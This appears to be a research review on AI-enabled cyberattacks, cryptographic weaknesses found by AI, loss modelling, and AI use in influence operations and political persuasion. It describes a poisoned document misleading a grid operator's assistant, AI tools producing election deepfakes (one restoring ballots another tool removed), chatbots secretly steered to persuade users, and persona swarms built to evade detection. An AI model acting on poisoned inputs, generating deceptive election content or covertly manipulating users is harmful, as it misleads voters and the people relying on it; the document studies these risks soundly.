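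AI may add new shared dependencies. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, point out that otherwise unrelated companies may use the same models, data and cloud services. In their example, a grid operator uses an AI assistant to help diagnose faults. An attacker corrupts a document the assistant relies on, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible action, and a tired engineer accepts it. Other tools then reuse the bad information. The example shows how a failure might spread along a path that would not appear on a map of cables and pipes, but it gives no basis for estimating the damage.

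Simultaneous attacks are worse than the same attacks spread over a year because victims compete for help. If 100 specialist teams each need a week to restore one organisation, 100 victims can recover within a week, but the last of 1,000 victims will take ten weeks to recover. Attackers have so far also been short of skilled people. If AI agents end that shortage, simultaneous attacks could grow faster than the number of people who can repair the damage.

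Physical damage can take the longest to repair. In 2007, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by making its circuit breaker open and close at the wrong moments. Stuxnet, malware that the United States and Israel are widely believed to have built, destroyed about 1,000 uranium centrifuges in Iran. For a power grid, the greatest worry is losing large transformers, which can weigh hundreds of tonnes and are often built to order. In the mid-2020s, buyers commonly waited two to four years for one. An attack that destroyed dozens of them could cause outages that outlast every backup plan, though nobody has shown that hackers can do this to a protected grid.

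### When the shared flaw is in the mathematics

Even more systems depend on the same cryptography than on any single program. When a customer connects to a bank, both computers use published mathematical methods to agree on a secret key and to check that the bank is genuine. Many of these methods rely on a calculation that is easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two huge prime numbers almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way to recover the primes from the result. A fast way to recover them would endanger every system that relies on this problem being hard, whoever wrote its software.

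An attacker who could break such a method might read private messages or forge the digital signatures used to verify that a software update comes from its real maker. A malicious update could then pass as genuine on any machine that trusted that maker, though the attacker would still have to deliver it to those machines.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had, in separate tests, exposed weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that secure internet traffic. These are flaws in the mathematics itself, not in any one program, so they were there from the start. The results known a few months earlier were less worrying. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature method, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a very common cipher.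 Neither attack affected any system in use.

The companies behind the December announcement did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, so outsiders cannot tell how much work an attack would take. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and the findings did not affect the American post-quantum standards, a newer set of cryptographic methods designed to resist future quantum computers. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed on the discovery. According to Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, he advised people to assume that it concerned anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two older families of methods. The Financial Times has since reported that the research did not break RSA-2048, a version of RSA used in online finance.

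British officials were similarly reassuring about the near term. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC confirmed the discovery was new and valid but did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. He estimated that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic. The NCSC kept its timetable, under which organisations should move their most important systems to post-quantum encryption by the end of 2030.

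The NSA was more urgent, telling the operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up the change to quantum-resistant encryption immediately. One reason is that adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, and new encryption cannot protect messages they have already copied. Forged signatures are easier to stop, because an updated computer can refuse the old type of signature. Otto (2026) argues in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that readiness depends on how easily an organisation can replace any algorithm, since researchers expect attacks to improve.

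Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027. Owners of old industrial equipment will find the change harder, because some controllers lack the memory to run the new methods. The discovery is good evidence that a weakness can go unnoticed in very many systems, and that some of those systems will take years to fix. But it is only weak evidence that mass harm is coming, because the people who found the weaknesses told defenders first and a replacement already exists.

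### What keeps losses down

Differences between sites are one of the main protections. Two power companies may use different controllers, wire them differently and give the same switch different names, so malware written for one may do nothing at the other. This protection was strongest when experts had to study each site by hand. AI could weaken it by speeding up that study, as Claroty's 28-minute recreation of its refrigeration research suggests. But an attacker would need details of each site that its owner may never have put online.

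Many services can also run without their computers for a while. In Ukraine in 2015, engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which is why the blackout lasted hours instead of days. Hospitals can go back to paper, though staff then work more slowly and make more mistakes. A company loses this option if it automates its plant and then dismisses the people who knew how to run it manually.

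Backups limit data loss if the attacker cannot reach them. NotPetya destroyed nearly all of Maersk's copies of the directory that controlled access to its network. One copy survived in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected it. Maersk used that copy to rebuild about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. Ransomware gangs therefore look for backups. The security company Sophos found that 57 percent of attempts to compromise backups succeeded.

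A very large attack is also hard to prepare in secret. Suppose an attacker hides in 100 networks for six months, and each intrusion has a 2 percent chance of discovery every month. The chance that nobody finds any of them is about one in 200,000. One discovery might not expose the rest, especially if the attacker uses different tools in each network, but it would give defenders a reason to look for others. AI might lower the risk of discovery by shortening the preparation.

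The NCSC's *Cyber chief*, a news release from November 2026, warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on its critical infrastructure within two years. That forecast is cautious, given the attacks of 2026. It is about whether such attacks will happen, not how severe they would be, and a country can suffer many of them without any lasting more than a few hours.

### What insurers imagine

In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge described a hypothetical cyberattack that damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and leaves 93 million people without power. They estimated that it would cost the American economy $243 billion, rising to more than $1 trillion if the attackers damaged more generators and repairs took longer.

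Lloyd's and Cambridge published a larger scenario in 2023, in which attackers disrupt a major financial payments system. The world economy loses $3.5 trillion over five years, an average of three versions of the scenario weighted by their relative likelihood. The mildest version costs $2.2 trillion and the most extreme $16 trillion. The extreme version must therefore have a weight of at most about 9 percent, since a larger weight would push the average above $3.5 trillion.

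Most of the $3.5 trillion is lost production and trade, measured against a forecast of what the economy would have produced without the attack, so it can't be compared with the property damage in California's definition of a catastrophe or the repair bills in most estimates of past attacks. The total is about two-thirds of one percent of world output over those five years. More importantly, the scenario assumes that the attack succeeds and that banks cannot quickly work around it, so it can show who would lose money but is not evidence that anyone could carry out the attack.

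It would be just as wrong to dismiss such scenarios because nothing like them has happened. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, call the habit of judging future risks only by past experience the Lucretius problem. They start from a standard insurance formula for the total loss by time t:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of disasters up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. Suppose a $1 trillion cyberattack happens on average once in 500 years. This risk adds $2 billion to the average annual loss, but a 20-year record has a 96 percent chance of containing no such attack. An analyst who relied on that record alone would probably estimate the risk at zero.

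Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate their likelihood and cost. Keeping the groups apart should stop the writers from inflating the odds of their own scenarios. American insurers already estimate losses from terrorism scenarios. In 2024 the US government asked them to do so for a radioactive car bomb on a particular street corner in Atlanta. But underwriters would still lack data, and they have far less evidence about a payments collapse than about a bomb, whose effects follow from known physics.

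### Putting numbers on AI misuse

A model published in December 2025 approaches the question from the other end, by estimating the cost of familiar attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine scenarios, from an amateur's phishing emails to sabotage of a power company. In each one, the expected loss per year is

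number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

Their most detailed scenario concerns criminal groups of about ten people that use ransomware against firms with 75 to 250 employees. They estimate that, without AI, 10 such groups each make 200 attempts a year. An attempt must get through nine steps, each with a 50 to 90 percent chance of success, so 6.4 percent of attempts succeed, or 128 a year. Each successful attack costs about $0.8 million, including $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 in ransom, averaged over all victims, most of whom don't pay. The total is about $102 million a year.

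The result is sensitive to every input. The last column shows how the total changes when one input varies across its range and the others stay at their best estimates.

| Input | Best estimate | Range | Resulting annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 1 to 40 | $10 million to $410 million |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 75 to 500 | $38 million to $256 million |
| Chance that the attacker's code runs (one of the nine steps) | 50% | 20% to 90% | $41 million to $184 million |
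| Harm per success | $0.8 million | $0.35 million to $1.9 million | $45 million to $243 million |

The recovery cost has the best support because it comes from a survey of companies, although a security vendor commissioned the survey. The number of groups depends on several assumptions. Murray and colleagues start with 700 ransomware crews and assume that about 200 are ten-person groups. They then guess, or take from other sources, the shares of these groups that attack firms of this size, that both steal and encrypt data, and that enter through a software flaw.

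The number of attempts is also largely a guess. Murray and colleagues made three estimates, of 150, 350 and 400, and settled on 200. They got 350 by dividing known successes by an assumed success rate of 10 percent. Dividing by the 6.4 percent they use elsewhere would give about 550. The chances of success at each step are also expert judgements, because victims rarely report failed attacks.

Estimating how AI would change these losses requires further judgement. Murray and colleagues asked how each input would change if attackers had a model that could solve certain hacking puzzles. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers. Expected losses with the AI of autumn 2025 were higher in seven of the nine scenarios and lower in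 the other two. The researchers attribute the decreases partly to Claude giving narrower ranges than the original estimates.

Claude also estimated annual losses for the ransomware scenario. Its most likely figure was about $103 million with the AI of autumn 2025, and $196 million with a model that could solve every puzzle in the two tests. Neither figure can be compared directly with the $102 million above, which comes from multiplying best estimates together. The ranges were wide and largely overlapped, running from $9 million to $1.7 billion in the first case and from $30 million to $2.9 billion in the second. The human experts expected much larger increases, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

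The direction of the result is more believable than its size. The model assumes that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders do not improve, and both assumptions raise the estimate. It also counts only financial losses. The experts gave ranges for average losses, which are a poor guide to rare extremes. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that harm per attack probably has a "fat tail", meaning that a few enormous losses could make up much of the total, and they suggest modelling those losses separately.

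Even the $2.9 billion at the top of the range would be a year's total from many separate attacks on medium-sized firms, and less than a third of what NotPetya cost. Such losses could keep growing for years without any single attack becoming a catastrophe. A year with few ransomware attacks would also be very weak evidence about the chance of an attack that disabled a payments system or destroyed transformers across a continent.

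## How is synthetic media used to create political discord?

A fake video has no political effect until people see it and react, whereas hackers can shut down a company without persuading anybody. AI has made political content much cheaper to produce. It has done less to get that content seen and believed, although some researchers expect this to change.

### The main methods

The most familiar method is to fake an event or a politician's words. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center, an American institute that studies voting, asked popular AI tools for false election images, video and audio. Every tool produced something convincing. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a picture of someone stuffing ballots into a drop box, a forged government memo claiming millions of voters were ineligible, and an invented raid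 on a voter registration event. When one tool replaced the ballots in a picture with ordinary mail, the testers gave the picture to Google's Gemini, which put the ballots back.

To be effective, a political fake has to spread before anyone can refute it. Zelensky was able to answer a deepfake of himself the same day with his own video, but when a fake shows an invented poll worker at an unnamed drop box, there is no real person to respond. Officials would have to show that the event did not happen, which takes longer, and a fake released the night before a vote only has to be believed for a day.

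Operators can instead lie about who they are. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank that ChatGPT users in Russia promoted on social media. Its website listed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that some experts at an American research organisation also appeared there without their agreement. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, which gave the invented institute a history that could survive a quick search. Other operators pose as real news outlets. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports that Russian use of this tactic against the West rose by 850 percent in a year.

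A language model can also argue with thousands of people separately, adjusting its case to each reply. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, note that language models have shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings. But people online, unlike volunteers in an experiment, have not agreed to take part and need a reason to talk to a stranger. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026), drawing on an Anthropic investigation, describes an Iranian operator who exploited an Iranian activist's existing relationships by impersonating him. The operator gave Claude about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts and told it to imitate his writing. People who received the resulting messages did not know they came from an impersonator.

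Flooding a debate does not require readers' trust. Someone who wants to confuse people about an explosion might post ten incompatible explanations and hope that readers give up on finding the true one. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that no single post has to be credible. The posts do have to appear where people are already looking, such as under a popular broadcaster's reports.

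A politician can dismiss a genuine recording as AI-generated, and so benefit from fakes without making any. Researchers call this benefit the liar's dividend. The tactic depends on the public knowing how convincing fakes have become, and it works best when nobody can quickly authenticate the recording.

### What operators want to achieve

The number of people an operator has to influence depends on whether the aim is to change votes or prevent them. Suppose a candidate is set to win by 10,000 votes. To reverse the result by persuasion, an operator must get 5,001 of that candidate's supporters to switch sides, since each switch narrows the lead by two. Keeping a supporter at home narrows it by only one, so the operator would need to keep 10,001 at home. That may still be easier, because giving people the wrong polling date or scaring them with a fake raid does not require changing their politics.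 But the message must reach one side much more than the other, or the losses will cancel out.

An operator can try to discredit an election result without favoring a candidate. Whichever side loses already has a reason to believe claims of ballot stuffing, and the operator only needs to create doubt. Schroeder and colleagues argue that growing distrust of courts and electoral commissions could make people more willing to accept a postponed election or the rejection of certified results.

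Operators who want to inflame hostility between groups usually exploit an existing quarrel. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes Russian operatives who said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Some Ukrainians admire Bandera as a leader of the independence movement, while many Poles revile him because his movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish outlet covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. OpenAI considered this the widest-reaching influence operation it had found. AI contributed little to it, since the operatives used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors.

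Provoking street action takes the fewest people, because a few hundred angry people can start a riot even though they are too few to change a national vote. However, they have to come to the same place at the same time. In May 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency used two Facebook pages to call opposing rallies outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and people turned up to both.

### Seven writers who did not exist

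OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, exposed an Iranian operation that used seven invented Western writers to get such content to an audience. The operators placed almost 100 articles under these writers' names in roughly a dozen online outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. The articles appeared more often after war broke out between the United States and Iran.

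i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026) describes commentary by fake journalists that was often nuanced and not uniformly anti-Israel. One article criticised an Israeli minister while supporting Israel's security. Ahmed calls the articles fabricated news stories, but Mina points out that readers were not necessarily misled about the claims, only about who was making them.

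An operator asked ChatGPT in Persian to polish an English draft and adapt it to a particular outlet's submission guidelines, approved the changes, and then had ChatGPT write an email to the editor. ChatGPT also wrote a professional biography for one of the seven writers, "Michael Harrison". Several of them had social media profiles, so an editor who looked one up might find earlier articles, a biography and accounts that seemed to match.

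A column under the false byline "Ervin B. Hoskins" reached the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida, through PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with articles for years. The publisher thought the column suited his readers. He trusted PeaceVoice, which had not noticed the deception, and did not check who Hoskins was. Middle East Monitor, a London outlet with nearly two million Facebook followers, published at least 21 of the operation's articles. Others were posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where staff do not review posts in advance. Some outlets promoted the articles on their own social media accounts. The operators used ChatGPT to generate comments promoting the articles and to write dozens of batches of hostile replies to Iran International, a broadcaster critical of the Iranian government.

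ChatGPT mainly supplied fluent English and knowledge of what editors expect. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled a lot more to get such work published. The operators still had to choose the political line, find outlets that might accept the articles, run the false accounts and hide where they were. Instagram's public account information still placed "Hoskins" in Iran, although the account's biography said he was American. OpenAI thought the activity looked like a campaign for hire but could not identify the firm.

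### A Russian site before and after AI

The Iranian operators published about seven articles a month, while DC Weekly, a Russian-run website that posed as an American news outlet, published an average of 94 a day. Wack and colleagues collected the 22,889 articles it posted from April to November 2023. The site began using AI on 20 September, so the researchers could compare the same operation before and after the change.

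Before it used AI, DC Weekly copied articles almost word for word from partisan outlets such as The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. It then switched to having an OpenAI model rewrite stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The published text sometimes included notes from the model that revealed its instructions. In one, the model explained that the article favoured Republicans and Donald Trump and portrayed Democrats and Joe Biden negatively. In others, it scored stories for importance, so AI probably also helped choose what to publish.

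After the site switched to AI, its daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, and it covered a wider range of subjects. Wack and colleagues used the busier part of the period before AI as their baseline, because output had dropped in the two months before the switch and including those months would have made the increase look larger. They could not rule out that something else in the operation had changed at the same time. The Hamas attack on Israel, 17 days after the switch, also gave the site more news to cover.

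To test persuasiveness, the researchers randomly selected ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and ran a survey experiment with 880 American adults. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods. AI therefore let the site publish much more with no clear loss of quality. But the participants had agreed to read the articles, so the survey could not show how many Americans would have come across the site on their own.

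DC Weekly's best-known success was helping to spread a false story that Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated it. This success did not depend on the volume of articles, and the thousands of rewritten ones probably served mainly to make the site look genuine.

### Why readers are harder to get than articles

An account that posts twice as much may still reach the same few people. In January 2025 OpenAI described an Iranian account on X that followed 895 others but had only 157 followers. Its posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, if any.

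A large audience does not guarantee influence. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, the Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 people producing almost 1,000 items a week at the height of its campaign around the 2016 US election. Its content reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook. On Twitter, however, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the agency's content, and Schroeder and colleagues cite research that found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. A language model could now replace most of those 400 writers, but that alone would not make the content more influential.

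OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (content that stays within one community or platform) to 6 (a campaign that triggers a policy response or violence). None of the five operations it disclosed in May 2024 scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). In August 2026, OpenAI rated the International Burke Institute at the lower end of 3.

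OpenAI compared the campaigns it exposed in October 2026 and found that stories placed in established outlets appeared to have reached more people than fake accounts did. Established outlets already have readers who trust them. But their editors accept a limited number of articles, which may be why seven invented writers placed only seven a month between them, when ChatGPT could have drafted a hundred in a day. Exposure also makes editors more careful, and PeaceVoice has since tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions.

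Researchers disagree somewhat about how AI has affected the quality of disinformation campaigns. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, found that campaigns had become faster and larger, whereas many of their colleagues had expected them to become more sophisticated. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, thinks AI can increase the quantity of campaign material and improve its quality, but leaves open whether the campaigns influence public opinion.

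Some operators now write propaganda for search engines and AI assistants instead of people. A marketing firm working for the Israeli government created a fake American think tank, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which published more than 100 reports in little more than a week. Orr Bueno (2026), in *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching*, describes this as an apparent attempt to influence these systems. Schroeder and colleagues suspect a similar purpose behind the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. If the tactic worked, people would get the propaganda from an assistant they already trusted, and the operator wouldn't need any followers. The design of these sites is good evidence of what their makers intend, but it doesn't show that they have succeeded.

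### Swarms of AI personas

In a 2026 *Science* article, Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI could also help operators win an audience. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their wording, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

Older networks of automated accounts tend to post the same message on a rigid schedule, and platforms catch them by looking for accounts too similar to be independent. AI-run accounts in a swarm could be harder to catch this way because they could differ in slang, opinions and posting hours. One might post about football in a local group for months before mentioning an election, and by then people there would think it belonged to a neighbour.

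Swarms could also fake agreement. Suppose 30 of 100 residents discussing a proposal online support it. If 100 AI personas join and all support it, apparent support rises from 30 to 65 percent. Real residents may then change their minds or stop arguing. Schroeder and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and others in which groups agreed on a name for a picture. The groups tended to abandon that name when about a quarter of their members were working for the researchers and kept using another one. But people give up a name for a picture far more easily than a political loyalty.

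A swarm might learn what works by testing many versions of a message, but it needs a large enough audience. To tell reliably that one wording gets a response from 3 percent of readers and another from 2 percent, an operator needs almost 4,000 views of each. An account with 157 followers would take a very long time to collect them, while a thousand personas with ten views each would together have enough to compare two versions. However, responses measure attention, and the operator can rarely see how anyone votes, so the swarm might become very good at making people angry without moving them any closer to what the operator wants.

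Nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which applies the idea to Africa, finds that their components, including memory, adaptive planning and consistent personas, are already emerging. It does not count personas as a swarm if people still largely direct them, which would exclude the seven Iranian writers. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports on leaked documents suggesting that a Chinese company, GoLaxy, was using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The documents indicate what the company was trying to do, but not how many people it influenced.

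Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional. People may move to smaller groups or rely more on established news outlets, which would leave a swarm with fewer people to deceive. Platforms have mixed incentives to remove fake accounts, because the accounts inflate the activity figures that attract advertisers, but users may leave a site full of bots. A swarm also needs thousands of accounts that platforms have not closed, and operators cannot get those by improving the writing. They can already buy fake engagement and even whole influence campaigns cheaply from private sellers, so a government with money to spend could probably get the accounts too.

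## Does AI-made political content change beliefs and votes?

AI can change people's political opinions when researchers pay them to talk to it. Its effect seems much smaller in ordinary use, mainly because people seldom have long political conversations with a chatbot. Fake videos can damage a politician's reputation, though experiments have had mixed results on whether they do more harm than fake text. A small effect could still decide a very close election.

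### Arguing with a chatbot

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular side, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. The statements covered 707 issues, so the results don't depend on one unusual topic.

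Conversations lasting about nine minutes had an average effect of 9.4 points. GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg's team had a far larger sample and could detect smaller differences, so their finding that conversation helps is probably the better guide. The two studies nearly agree on tailoring, since giving the model personal information made it less than half a point more persuasive in the larger study.

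An operator may not need the largest model to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that using ten times as much computing in training adds only about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. They also had a small open-weight model draft at least 12 replies at each turn, while a second model picked the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching an earlier version of GPT-4o. But the second model was also a version of GPT-4o, so the experiment doesn't show that the small model could do this alone.

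Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could also change opinions of candidates in real elections. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, gives these results for people who initially opposed the candidate the chatbot was promoting:

| Election | Participants | Average shift on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | More than 2,300 | 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris, 1.5 towards Donald Trump |
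| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 points |

The shift towards Harris was roughly four times the effect of advertisements researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the American effect remained a month later, and that the chatbots were better at winning over opponents than at mobilising the candidate's existing supporters.

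Someone can move from 90 to 86 and still vote the same way, so a four-point shift does not mean that 4 percent of people changed their vote. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports more useful figures from David Rand, a senior author of both studies. About one in 25 American participants said they had changed their voting intention, as did about one in ten in Canada and Poland. Nobody checked how the participants actually voted.

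Later models may be even more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with, among others, elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. Few campaigns could hire debaters this skilled, and none could hire enough of them to talk with every undecided voter.

### More claims, less accuracy

Chatbots persuade mainly by supplying a large number of factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight sets of instructions, including telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive. Lin and colleagues found that their chatbots became far less persuasive when they could not use facts.

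More persuasive models were also less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62 percent of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78 percent were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Such conversations contained 22 claims each, of which six or seven (about 30 percent) were inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in the average conversation.

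The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Rand suspects that a model pushed to keep making factual claims eventually runs out of true ones. An operator could persuade people with accurate but one-sided claims, leaving fact-checkers little to correct.

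### Does a fake video deceive more than fake text?

Barari, Lucas and Munger, in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, worked with a professional actor to make deepfakes of invented scandals about Senator Elizabeth Warren, and presented the same scandals to other participants as audio or text. The sample was representative of the American public, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The video deceived 42 percent of those who saw it, the audio 44 percent and the text 42 percent, according to *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?*, a blog's summary of the research. The video lowered opinions of Warren little more than the other fakes did, and no more than an ordinary attack advertisement.

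By contrast, Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found in an experiment with 2,085 people that fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal badly damaged an innocent politician's reputation and changed voting intentions, while text-only fakes did not. The results may differ because many participants in the Warren study already had firm opinions of her, which left less for a video to change. Dan also found that videos made with traditional editing did as much damage as deepfakes. If that holds generally, AI mainly makes such videos cheaper and easier to produce.

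PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes experiments in the United States and the Netherlands in which deepfake videos damaged politicians' reputations even though viewers realised the videos were fake. The videos had small visual glitches and slightly unnatural voices, so more convincing fakes might have done more damage.

All three sets of experiments are better evidence of how people react to political content than of what current generators can do. People could often spot older fakes by their sound and movement. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, 2,215 participants were better at telling real political speeches from fake ones with sound and pictures than from the text alone, because they relied more on how the politician spoke than on what was said. But they found deepfakes that used the best synthetic voices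 of the time harder to detect than ones that used voice actors.

Newer generators have weakened these clues further. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, tested untrained viewers on real footage and on clips from recent tools, including Google's Veo 3. Viewers correctly identified 43 percent of the clips that AI had generated from a written description and 79 percent of those it had animated from a still image. They misjudged 36 percent of the real footage. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), which used clips from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, found that overconfidence in spotting AI videos was associated with intentions to share them.

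Both of these 2026 studies show that current fakes can look real, but neither concerned politics. A voter who sees a fake of a politician doing something wildly out of character has reasons to doubt it even if it looks real, though someone who already dislikes the politician may have fewer.

### Can politicians dismiss real evidence as fake?

Politicians can benefit from calling true reports false, an effect known as the liar's dividend, but the best experiments found it mostly for written reports. For *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal over a former politician's offensive remarks. Some then read an invented reply in which the politician called the report false. One version emphasised how hard it had become to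 know what was true, and the other blamed political opponents.

After written reports, the first reply raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations and the second by 0.21 (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). In the first experiment, 44 percent of people would not support the politician if he stayed silent, compared with 32 to 34 percent if he claimed the story was false. Even supporters of the opposing party became somewhat more favourable towards him.

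The tactic failed in three of four tests against video. In the fourth, in November 2022, just after the midterm elections, the reply blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues suggest that the elections may have made people more partisan, or that more of them had heard of deepfakes by then. The same reply had failed against video in early 2021, so the later result is weak evidence that it works generally.

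AI may also matter less to this tactic than the name suggests. Politicians who simply denied a written report, without mentioning misinformation, did about as well as those who called it misinformation, and the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Politicians have always had some incentive to lie about scandals. In one experiment, a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim removed the gain.

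Convincing AI video became widely available after these experiments ended, so the results for video could now be out of date. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes how Mubarak Ardol, a Sudanese politician, claimed in July 2023 that a recording of him was AI-generated. Most commenters did not believe him, partly because they thought AI could not produce the recording's inside jokes and local slang. Others told him he was not important enough for anyone to fake. People who comment on a politician's posts are not a random sample, but the objection about jokes and slang would be much less convincing today.

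### Why effects shrink outside experiments

A survey experiment guarantees that the message reaches someone who is paying attention. Participants in Lin's study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, which could have made them more resistant than unsuspecting voters. But most unsuspecting voters never start a conversation with such an AI, and those who do can leave after one sentence.

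For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Other participants kept an ordinary chatbot, and some of these had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

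| Treatment | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Change in support for a hypothetical ballot proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The one-point change in support was too small to distinguish from zero. The single conversation had a large effect in the same experiment, on the same issue, which rules out the explanation that AI could not change these people's minds.

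Hidden persuasion mostly failed because the chatbot rarely had a chance to attempt it. After five weeks, only a third of the participants had encountered the subject, universal basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, but 40 percent of participants still never encountered it. Universal basic income was also an easy case because it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs and money. Only 0.04 percent of conversations on the platform concerned abortion, and 0.3 percent concerned immigration.

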